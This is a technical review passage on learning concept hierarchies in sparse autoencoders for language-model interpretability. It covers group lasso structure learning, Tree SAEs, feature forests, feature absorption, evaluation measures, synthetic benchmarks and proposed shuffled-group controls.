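Frecon, Salzo and Pontil (2018), in *Bilevel learning of the Group Lasso structure*, learn disjoint groups from many regressions that share them. They can't try every division, since there are more than 10^93 ways to divide 100 variables into ten groups. Instead they give each variable a degree of membership in every group, between 0 and 1, with the degrees adding up to one. They then alternate two steps:

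1. With the memberships fixed, solve a group lasso for every regression on training data.
2. Measure the prediction error on separate validation data, and shift the memberships in the direction that lowers it.

The second step needs a derivative, but the group lasso is not differentiable everywhere, so they use a smooth approximate solver.

In Frecon and colleagues' main simulation, 500 regressions shared ten groups of ten variables. Each regression had 50 observations and at most two active groups. The method recovered the groups well, and its coefficients were nearly as accurate as those of a group lasso given the true groups. When they allowed 20 groups instead of ten, nine of the ten spare groups stayed empty. Accuracy got worse with fewer regressions. *Relax and penalize* (2023) extends the method to learn λ along with the groups.

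A language model provides plenty of regressions with the same dictionary, one for each token, and one could hold out some entries of each activation for validation. The size of the problem is a bigger obstacle, because when the number of groups is unknown, Frecon and colleagues' method allows as many groups as variables, which means 5.4 billion group memberships for 73,728 atoms. The groups are also disjoint, so they can't be nested.

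Shervashidze and Bach (2015), in *Learning the Structure for Structured Sparsity*, start from a list of candidate groups, which can overlap, and learn each group's weight in the latent group lasso. They model each group's part of the code as a random draw that is usually small and occasionally large, with a typical size that differs by group. They estimate these sizes from all the problems together. A group with a typical size of zero gets an infinite weight, which removes it.

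The case of two variables shows how data can reveal the groups. In a plot of animal's coefficient against dog's, with one point per text, the points far from the origin lie in all directions if the two concepts form a group. If each concept is its own group, most of those points lie along the axes, because large coefficients are rare and seldom occur together. With 5,000 simulated problems, the method could tell these cases apart when the signal was strong, but only at a suitable setting of an extra parameter that removes weak groups. With that parameter at zero, the method attributed everything to the single variables, and at a high setting, to the pair.

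A larger simulation has ten variables and 10,000 problems. Its relevant groups are {1}, {1,2} and so on up to {1,2,3,4,5}, which match the ancestor groups in a concept hierarchy that forms a chain of five concepts. The method found these groups at a suitable setting, but they did not help it remove noise. Its error was 43.0, compared with 42.8 for a model that learned only a separate weight for each coefficient and 58.4 for one that treated all coefficients alike. Good reconstruction apparently depended almost entirely on learning which variables tend to be large, rather than how they are nested.

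Shervashidze and Bach compared their learned groups with the fixed wavelet tree of Jenatton and colleagues on four photographs. The learned groups did better on one and worse on another, with no clear difference on the other two.

Gregor, Szlam and LeCun (2011), in *Structured sparse coding via lateral inhibition*, learn the structure and the dictionary together from unlabelled inputs. Their penalty is

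Σ Sᵢⱼ |zᵢ| |zⱼ|

where the sum runs over pairs of atoms and Sᵢⱼ is the price of using atoms i and j together. Each atom has a fixed total amount of this inhibition. Training moves it away from pairs that often fire together and towards pairs that rarely do. On pictures of faces, the method learned to place facial features in the right locations.

This penalty can express that dog and wolf exclude each other, which the overlapping and latent group lassos cannot. But it is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two concepts is the parent. It is also zero for a code with one active atom, so it doesn't penalize a dog atom that has absorbed animal. Once the animal atom has stopped firing on dog texts, the two atoms never fire together, and training can add inhibition between them, which would make the absorption harder to undo.

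### The price of an unknown structure

How much data does it take to learn a structure instead of being given it? Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, provide a way to count. They assign every possible support F a length cl(F) in bits, subject to

Σ 2^(−cl(F)) ≤ 1

Giving some supports short descriptions therefore means giving others longer ones. With random measurements, recovering a code takes on the order of |F| + cl(F) measurements, where |F| is the size of the support and cl(F) is the length of its description. Without structure, describing k active variables out of p takes k log₂(2p) bits. Known groups or a known tree shorten the description and so reduce the number of measurements, as in the results of Huang and Zhang and of Baraniuk and colleagues.

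The same counting gives the number of extra bits needed when the structure is unknown. With N candidate structures, one can name the right one in log₂ N bits and then use its descriptions. If each of 73,728 features has one other feature as its parent, or none, naming the tree takes at most 1.2 million bits. For a single token, this far exceeds the 860 or so bits needed to list 50 active features without any structure. Spread over 500 million tokens that share the tree, it adds about 0.002 bits per token.

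This calculation assumes a known dictionary, as Huang and colleagues do. It suggests that there is enough text to learn concept hierarchies. Having to infer the codes as well is the harder problem.

### A tree that changes during training

*Tree SAE* describes an SAE that learns its links along with its atoms. It arranges the features in two or four layers. Each feature has one parent in an earlier layer, or none, and a gate sets it to zero unless its parent is active. The main part of the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer:

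Σ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers l, and x̂ₗ is layer l's contribution to the reconstruction. The first layer therefore has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

A dog feature below animal can't turn animal off, because the gate would then turn dog off too. But as in the H-SAE, a first-layer atom that merges the two concepts gives a lower loss than separate animal and dog features, and only the limited size of that layer discourages merging. In the sparsest two-layer version in the main experiments, about 26 first-layer features and 6 second-layer features fire on each token, so at least 20 of the 26 typically have no active child.

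Some features end up under parents that rarely fire, and these features learn nothing. The training procedure gives new parents to features that have been silent for 10 million tokens. It does so every 3,000 steps at first and at most every 10,000 steps later. For each possible parent, it adds up the training loss on the tokens where that parent fires. It then sets the number of children per parent by assigning them one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child, counting the new one. If the loss totals are 90 for animal and 40 for pet, and there are four children to assign, animal gets three and pet gets one. Halfway through training, the features that are still silent lose their parents and can fire freely.

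In a test with four layers, almost no features stayed dead with reassignment, while 8% of the features in one layer stayed dead without it. But the rule depends only on how much error a parent has left, not on what the parent or child represents. It also moves only dead features. If a wolf feature starts under a pet feature, and the pet feature broadens until it fires on wolves too, the wolf feature stays alive and remains under the wrong parent.

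The experiments used 24,576 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs showed about as little feature absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs, while reconstructing the activations better than both. Tree SAEs also contained substantially more parent-child pairs in which both atoms were close to the direction of the child's concept, though some of the learned links did not meet this criterion.

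### A forest across several dictionaries

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan et al., 2026) trains four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE reconstructs the activation by itself with about 50 active features. A feature in a larger SAE can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, and these links form a "feature forest".

Training ties a parent to its children in two ways. It penalizes the squared difference between the parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions, with a weight of 0.01. It also replaces the parent's contribution with that sum at random, 5% of the time. Every 5,000 steps, training assigns each feature to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of features with the weakest matches get no parent.

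In this design a child replaces its parent instead of adding a difference to it. Suppose animal contributes v on the dog text, and the whole concept is v + r. The unweighted penalty is then 1 if dog contributes v + r, and 2 if it contributes only r. A text about animals in general has a penalty of 1 unless some child fires. The forest therefore treats a parent as the sum of its children, whereas a tree penalty allows animal to be active alone.

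One advantage is that animal and dog are in separate codes, so they don't share a limit on non-zeros. A whole-dog atom in one dictionary therefore doesn't favor leaving animal inactive in another. Absorption can still occur within a dictionary. On the first-letter test, the average absorbed fraction was 8% in the largest dictionary, compared with 16% for a separately trained SAE. At the smallest dictionary size, it was below 2% for both methods.

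Luo and colleagues compared the forest with links that the same similarity rule chose between separately trained SAEs. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, average activation coverage was 77% in the forest and 66% for the links between separate SAEs. In Qwen3-4B it was only 35% and 31%, so a child usually fired without its parent. Some of the improvement comes directly from the training penalty, which is lower when parents and children fire together. As more independent evidence, a language model that judged pairs from example texts also rated more parent-child relations as valid in the forest.

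### Graphs built after training

A simpler method is to train an ordinary SAE, measure activation coverage for pairs of features, and draw an arrow between two features wherever coverage exceeds a threshold. Grandien and colleagues do this for several kinds of SAE trained on image embeddings. They build the graphs from 500,000 images and remove very small components and features with too many links. A feature can have several parents, so dog can be under both animal and pet.

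For a TopK SAE trained on CLIP, the graph included about a third of the features, mostly in two levels. An SAE with nested sparsity levels gave a deeper graph. This graph placed roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under one concept, "pool". CLIP learns from captions, so the shared word probably explains the "pool" group.

The MP-SAE's graph for CLIP was empty because its encoder rarely activates similar features together. A different measure of similarity produced a graph from the same SAE, but the arrows were not meaningful. A missing arrow can therefore result from the encoder or the measure, and need not mean the embeddings lack a hierarchy.

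### How absorption hides a true link

Methods that infer groups from firings have a circular problem because they need the codes to find the hierarchy, but absorption has already removed evidence of the hierarchy from the codes.

Suppose a dog feature fires on 100 tokens, all in texts about animals, but the animal feature doesn't fire on 80 of them because the dog atom has absorbed the animal direction. The activation coverage of this true link is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard it. A penalty based on the resulting groups wouldn't link animal and dog, so it would do nothing to make the animal feature fire again, and the link would get the same low score from the next set of codes.

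Shervashidze and Bach's approach would have the same difficulty if applied to these codes, because absorption moves the points for dog texts onto dog's axis, a pattern that indicates separate groups.

Keeping the link would help, though not immediately. With a dictionary that has v for animal and the merged atom (v + r)/√2 for dog, the tree penalty with unit weights and λ = 0.1 gives activations of 1.05 for dog and 0.24 for animal on the dog text, although animal's true strength is 1. Coverage is perfect, but dog's atom still contains animal's direction. Further training could separate the two, because the tree penalty favours the faithful atoms as long as dog stays below animal in the tree. If a threshold has removed the link, the penalty no longer favours them.

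Measuring coverage from scores instead of codes may avoid some of this. The inner product of v with v + r is 1 whether or not the encoder activates animal, so all 100 tokens would count as evidence for the link. This works only if animal's atom is correct, as it was in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, and interference from other active atoms is small. Real SAEs may not meet either condition. The links could instead come from WordNet or from classifiers trained on labelled text, but then the groups would no longer be learned from the activations alone.

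### Unrelated parents with perfect coverage

The opposite error also occurs. *Tree SAE* examines a feature that fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Its atom is close to the direction in which the activations vary most. Most of the narrower, interpretable features have perfect coverage with it as their parent. In another case, a feature for times such as weekdays and "morning" has perfect coverage of a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature fires weakly on those words.

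The table applies these patterns to the dog feature, using made-up numbers. The last column divides coverage by the share of all tokens on which the candidate fires. That share is the coverage expected by chance.

| Possible parent of dog | Share of all tokens | Firings with dog, out of 100 | Coverage | Coverage relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, mostly absorbed | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 20 |
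| Frequent feature, independent of dog | 20% | 20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Frequent feature that always fires with dog | 20% | 100 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Time feature that fires weakly with dog | 0.4% | 100 | 1.0 | 250 |

No threshold on coverage can keep animal and reject the others. Dividing coverage by its chance level ranks animal above both frequent features, but ranks the time feature first. Ignoring weak firings would remove the time feature, but true parents can fire weakly too. Grandien and colleagues describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent's activation falls as the child's rises.

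*Tree SAE* adds a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. The method trains a linear classifier to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and takes the classifier's direction to represent the child's concept. Both the parent's and the child's atoms must have high cosine similarity with this direction. The link between time and politics fails this test.

The condition doesn't detect absorption by itself. If the classifier's direction is v + r, animal's atom has a cosine of 0.71 with it. Dog's atom has a cosine of 0.71 if it is r and 1 if it is merged. The condition uses the lower of the two cosines, which is 0.71 either way. It can also give the wrong parent a higher score. For a feature that fires on "Monday", a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the classifier's direction better than the time feature did. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires high coverage,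 so a true link can still fail if absorption has lowered its coverage.

### Drift and random seeds

Features keep changing during training, so a link that was right early on may later connect different concepts. Luo and colleagues tested this by fixing the forest early. They predicted that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does, and measured how often this prediction was wrong. This mismatch was 24.2 with the fixed forest and 21.3 with regular updates. Requiring every feature to have a parent gave 24.0, which supports leaving some features without one.

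Updating the links can also reinforce mistakes. After a wrong link forms, the forest's penalty pulls the contributions of parent and child together. That can make their directions more similar, which makes the link more likely to remain after the next update. The effect may be small because the penalty has a low weight, but a link that remains at the end of training is not independent evidence of a real relation.

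Different random seeds can also lead to different links. Grandien and colleagues trained each kind of SAE with three seeds and found that the graphs' sizes were stable. The TopK graphs for CLIP, for example, had 2,120 ± 42 features and 3,011 ± 77 arrows. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process, but graphs of the same size can contain different features and arrows.

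The 40% overlap that Nelson and colleagues found between the active features of two runs suggests that links could vary a lot from run to run. If the runs have equally many active features, a feature that fires in one has about a 57% chance of firing in the other. If agreement on animal were independent of agreement on dog, then when both features fire on a token in one run, both would fire on it in the other only about a third of the time. This estimate is rough because the two are unlikely to be fully independent, but activation coverage is calculated from these joint firings.

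A stricter test would match atoms across several runs with different random seeds and keep only the arrows that recur. This would remove some accidental arrows but would not restore those that absorption hides, because an objective that rewards merging "animal" into "dog" does so whatever the seed.

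## Testing whether a recovered hierarchy is right

An arrow in the learned graph may connect two unrelated concepts even if it recurs in every training run. Nobody has a correct graph of the concepts inside a language model to compare it with, so researchers have used measures that need no reference graph, or artificial data whose hierarchy they chose themselves.

### Seven measures for a graph of concepts

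Grandien and colleagues propose requirements that an arrow from a parent feature p to a child feature c should meet, and define a numerical score for each. Here z_p and z_c are the strengths of the two features on one input.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| A feature responds to similar inputs | Specificity score (below) |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of arrows where the child has the higher specificity score |
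| Siblings resemble each other | Average cosine between the siblings' typical inputs |
| An active child implies an active parent | P(z_p > 0, given z_c > 0), which is activation coverage |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | P(z_p ≥ z_c, given that both are active) |
| An active parent usually has an active child | P(some child is active, given z_p > 0) |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation of z_p with the strongest child, on inputs where some child is active |

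The specificity score is

Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where the sums run over pairs of inputs, aᵢ is the feature's strength on input i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and eᵢ is an embedding of that input. Dog should score higher than animal, because two pictures of dogs usually resemble each other more than two pictures of animals do.

Grandien and colleagues checked the first three measures on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The child class was more specific than its parent in 94% of cases. This check can't validate the other four measures, because class membership is nested by definition and doesn't vary in strength.

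The requirement on strengths is also debatable. Suppose dog's difference r is twice as long as animal's direction v. A faithful code with unit-length atoms then gives animal a strength of 1 and dog a strength of 2 on every dog text, so it fails the test each time. Grandien and colleagues allow exceptions on single inputs (an egg can be more obvious in a picture than the fact that a chicken laid it), but they expect the rule to hold on average.

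### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and on the image patches inside Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,144 features, with 64 active at a time. The H-SAE comes with its own graph. For the others, they drew an arrow when at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on inputs where the parent was active. The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

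| SAE | Features in the graph | Arrows | Features on level three or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

Only the SAE with nested sparsity levels produced a deep graph, and some of that depth may come from near-duplicate features. About 1,700 of its features, mainly on the lower levels, fire with their closest sibling on more than half of the images where either fires. Specificity also rises clearly from the first level to the second, but hardly at all after that.

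In the H-SAE's graph, sub-features were almost never more specific than their parents, and their specificity scores were close to what random images would give. In one example, the parent feature responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most strongly activated one of its sub-features had nothing obvious in common. Evidently, a sub-feature can have perfect coverage without being meaningful.

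This result may depend on the size of the H-SAE. It had only 361 top-level features, with 32 active per image, so an average parent fired on 9% of all images. Sixteen sub-features can hardly divide a parent that broad into narrow concepts. In an H-SAE with 16,384 top-level features, one of the sizes Muchane and colleagues trained on text, an average parent would fire on 0.2% of inputs if 32 were active at a time.

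The EWG-SAE, which penalises some groups of features less than others, was no better than a plain TopK SAE and often slightly worse. Grandien and colleagues matched the two SAEs on the number of active features but not on reconstruction. On DINOv2, the EWG-SAE left 30% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE left 20%, so part of the difference in the graphs could come from the EWG-SAE's worse fit. On Gemma-4, the EWG-SAE fit slightly better than the TopK SAE.

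A graph can score high on one measure and still be meaningless. In the matching pursuit SAE's graph for CLIP, which is not based on coverage, the parent was at least as strong as the child 94% of the time, but the child was more specific in only 3% of pairs.

### Soft absorption

Even when parent and child both fire, the parent can get weaker as the child gets stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption.

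An atom that mixes the two concepts, such as the earlier (v + 2r)/√5, produces exactly this pattern. Suppose animal's true strength is 1.5 in every dog text and dog's varies from 1 to 2. With that atom and v, the exact codes are:

| True strength of dog | Coefficient of animal | Coefficient of dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.24 |

The animal coefficient halves even though the amount of "animal" in the text stays the same. Activation coverage stays at 100%, so a coverage test would miss the problem.

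The correlation between the atoms' strengths can detect absorption, but the value to expect from faithful atoms depends on how the true strengths are related. If the true strengths of animal and dog vary independently and by the same amount, faithful atoms give a correlation of zero and the mixed atom gives about −0.45. If dog's true strength grows with animal's, faithful atoms give a positive correlation. A low positive correlation is therefore ambiguous, but a negative one is hard to explain without absorption or some other competition between the features.

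In the experiments, the average correlation was positive for every type of SAE, but each type had many parents with a negative correlation. The measure includes inputs on which a child fires and the parent doesn't, so ordinary absorption contributes to some of these values. Both Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent strengths might be more useful than a sparser SAE with inconsistent strengths.

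### What the image results imply for text

All of these data are visual, and even the Gemma-4 experiment used only image patches, with no text prompt. The rankings were similar for all three models. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in how people train SAEs rather than in the embeddings.

Soft absorption probably occurs in text too, because the argument for it depends only on which concepts occur together and how strongly. The depth of the graphs and the scores of particular designs are less likely to carry over to language models, because a CLIP vector summarises a whole picture, whereas a language model's activation belongs to one token and also helps predict the next. The specificity score would need changes, since it relies on an embedding in which similar inputs are close together.

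Graphs recovered from text may also contain more arrows that don't mean "is a kind of". *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examines a graph of features in a language model and classifies an arrow as taxonomic if the two features share at least half of their eight strongest tokens. In one part of the graph, 99.6% of 916 arrows failed this test, and in the rest 95.2% of 3,409 did. The paper interprets the failing arrows as predictive, meaning that one feature indicates the context in which another will fire. But the test is strict enough that a correct taxonomic arrow might fail it, since the strongest tokens for animal could be "animal" and "creature", and those for dog "dog" and "puppy".

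### Artificial data with known trees

*SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 features, each assigned a random direction in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, its strength grows with the parent's, and siblings never fire together. About 34 features are active in an average sample. The benchmark trains SAEs with only 4,096 atoms, on the grounds that a real language model also has more concepts than any SAE has atoms.

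Two scores measure recovery. The first pairs atoms with true directions one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine, and reports their average cosine. The second matches each learned feature to its closest true one and measures how well it predicts when that one fires:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the learned feature's firings on which the true feature also fires, and R is the share of the true feature's firings on which the learned feature also fires.

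Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries had the best scores on both, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best sparsity level, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar scores, in the middle of the ranking. The ranking was the same with deeper trees, which had two children per feature and six levels below the root. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.97, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract.

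Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. To find out why, *SynthSAEBench* varies the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The true directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the dimensions decreased, the matching pursuit SAE explained more of the variance while its recovery scores fell, and every other SAE explained less of the variance. In a small space, some atom always happens to fit the residual. By a rough calculation, 25 steps of matching pursuit with 4,096 random, untrained atoms would explain about two thirds of an activation in 256 dimensions but only about a sixth in 1,536.

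That matters for structured penalties because solving them exactly also takes repeated steps per token. A better solver could improve the reconstruction by fitting this kind of overlap without finding better concepts.

The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with 100 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest atom was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. They used different training settings and a different score. Their score uses the closest atom for every true direction, whereas one-to-one pairing with 4,096 atoms scores only 4,096 of the 16,384 directions. Features that have stopped firing may also contribute, since *SynthSAEBench* reports many of them in Matryoshka SAEs at low sparsity levels and adds a training term to revive them.

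Both scores treat features separately, so an SAE could do well on them without indicating that animal is the parent of dog. The true parent-child links are known, so one could score a learned graph against them, but the published comparison does not. It also leaves out the H-SAE, *Tree SAE* and every group lasso penalty. Because the generator produces only trees, the comparison can't test a concept with two parents.

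### Random baselines

A measure that distinguishes real concepts from arbitrary ones should give a trained SAE a far higher score than one with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with atoms fixed at random directions, with encoder weights fixed at random values, or with each atom constrained to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features.

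| | Fully trained | Atoms near random start | Random atoms | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give 0.50 in the second row. Written explanations of features were also nearly as accurate for the near-random atoms (0.88) as for the fully trained ones (0.90).

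Despite their name, the near-random atoms have plenty of room to represent concepts, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68. The trained SAEs were still usually better, with a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing across layers, models and baselines.

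Korznikov and colleagues did not measure hierarchies, where chance matches are a greater danger. With 73,728 features there are 5.4 billion possible arrows between them, so some will pass almost any threshold by accident. Building a graph from an SAE with random parts would show how many, and any of the studies above could add this test with little extra work.

### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six common quality measures. One of them seems well suited to hierarchies because it resembles a test of siblings, but it can be useless in practice. It switches off the features that matter most for detecting one class and checks whether this harms detection of that class more than detection of related ones. On *SynthSAEBench* data, with four sibling leaves of a tree as the classes, the score had a rank correlation of −0.03 with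 the accuracy of the atoms at the standard setting, and −0.69 with F1. On Gemma-2-2B, versions of the score that switch off many features worsened during training.

Small differences between designs are also hard to detect. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four levels, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the four variants from one another despite the noise between seeds and between checkpoints, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The audit left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses a single fault, so it does not estimate the noise in the first-letter results, which are much of the evidence for hierarchical SAEs.

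Another of Chanin's controls shuffled the atoms of a trained SAE but left its encoder unchanged. Scores for concept detection and written explanations stayed the same, because both depend only on when features fire, but the score for editing facts fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Activation coverage also depends only on when features fire, so this shuffle would not change a graph based on coverage. A convincing test of a hierarchy therefore has to involve the atoms too, as the second condition in *Tree SAE* does.

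### The shuffled-group control

A structured penalty changes the code whether or not its groups are right. It shrinks coefficients, changes how many are active, and makes any parent in the graph fire more often with its children. Comparing an SAE that uses the penalty with a plain SAE can't separate these effects from the benefit of correct groups. Separating them requires a second SAE with the same penalty but wrong groups.

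Suppose the true trees place dog and wolf under animal, and car and lorry under vehicle. A shuffled version places car and wolf under animal, and dog and lorry under vehicle, but keeps the same group sizes, overlaps and weights. Ideally, the shuffle swaps only concepts that are about equally common, because a graph that puts a frequent concept under a rare one would be too easy to beat.

Comparing a tree with a shuffled version is informative only if the groups refer to identified features. If training can assign any concept to any node, shuffling the tree only renames its nodes. One can identify features by fixing the dictionary in advance and labeling its features, or by tying certain features to known concepts during training. For designs that fix only the shape of the hierarchy, such as the H-SAE, the closest equivalent is to shuffle the learned parent-child links after training and compare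 the scores.

The same λ can also produce a denser code with one set of groups than with another. Each version should therefore be run at several values of λ, so that the versions can be compared at equal numbers of active features and again at equal explained variance. If the true groups do better in only one of these comparisons, the benefit may come from a different trade-off between sparsity and fit.

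The outcome measure should be one that the penalty does not directly reward. Coverage is unsuitable because it would rise even if car were placed under animal. F1 against labelled text is better, because an animal feature that fires on cars loses precision. The researcher should choose λ, the weights and any thresholds on some families of concepts and report results on others. Holding out individual children, such as wolf, would also show whether the parent has learned the general concept or only a list of its known children.

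If the true groups were no better than shuffled ones, they would beat all 19 shuffles by luck one time in 20. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one graphics processor, so training 20 on one processor would take ten days, plus the extra time for the penalty. On *SynthSAEBench*, where training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes, all 20 would take less than seven hours, and the true groups would be known.

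### Studies that come close

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) impose a known taxonomy on the activations of GPT-2 Small. They stack three SAEs, one for each level, with one labelled feature per concept, and train each parent feature to fire whenever one of its children does. They test the result on child concepts left out of training. For example, SAEs trained with honeybee but not beetle still activate the insect feature on questions about beetles. Parents of unseen concepts were up to 38 percentage points easier to identify than with the baselines.

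This comes close to the held-out part of the control, but the main baselines change which features represent the concepts and leave the taxonomy intact. If a shuffled taxonomy put honeybee and cow under one invented parent, a question about beetles might still activate that parent because beetles resemble honeybees. The taxonomy also has only 18 concepts at the bottom level, and Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about it, so the experiment shows that an SAE can read out a small hierarchy that the model has just learned.

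*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tests plain SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models, using known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of all three hierarchies, recovery was best at one of the two largest widths, and some parent concepts that disappeared at medium widths came back at larger ones. This conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs absorb more, though they studied single tokens rather than whole texts. If the result also holds for activations, a structured penalty would have to beat a wider SAE as well as shuffled groups.

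Zhang and colleagues use held-out families, with groups of unrelated words as a control, but they study TopK SAEs without any group penalty, and they name a more closely matched control as the next step. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses a closely matched control that reassigns every coefficient to a random other feature, preserving the number and size of the active coefficients on each input. Reconstruction gets much worse in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which shows that the identity of individual features matters. The same kind of exact matching would also suit tests of feature groups.

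*Tree SAE* supports its learned trees with examples and by showing that sibling features fire together less than 3% of the time. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens would also rarely fire together, so a tree with its children shuffled among parents might pass this test just as easily.
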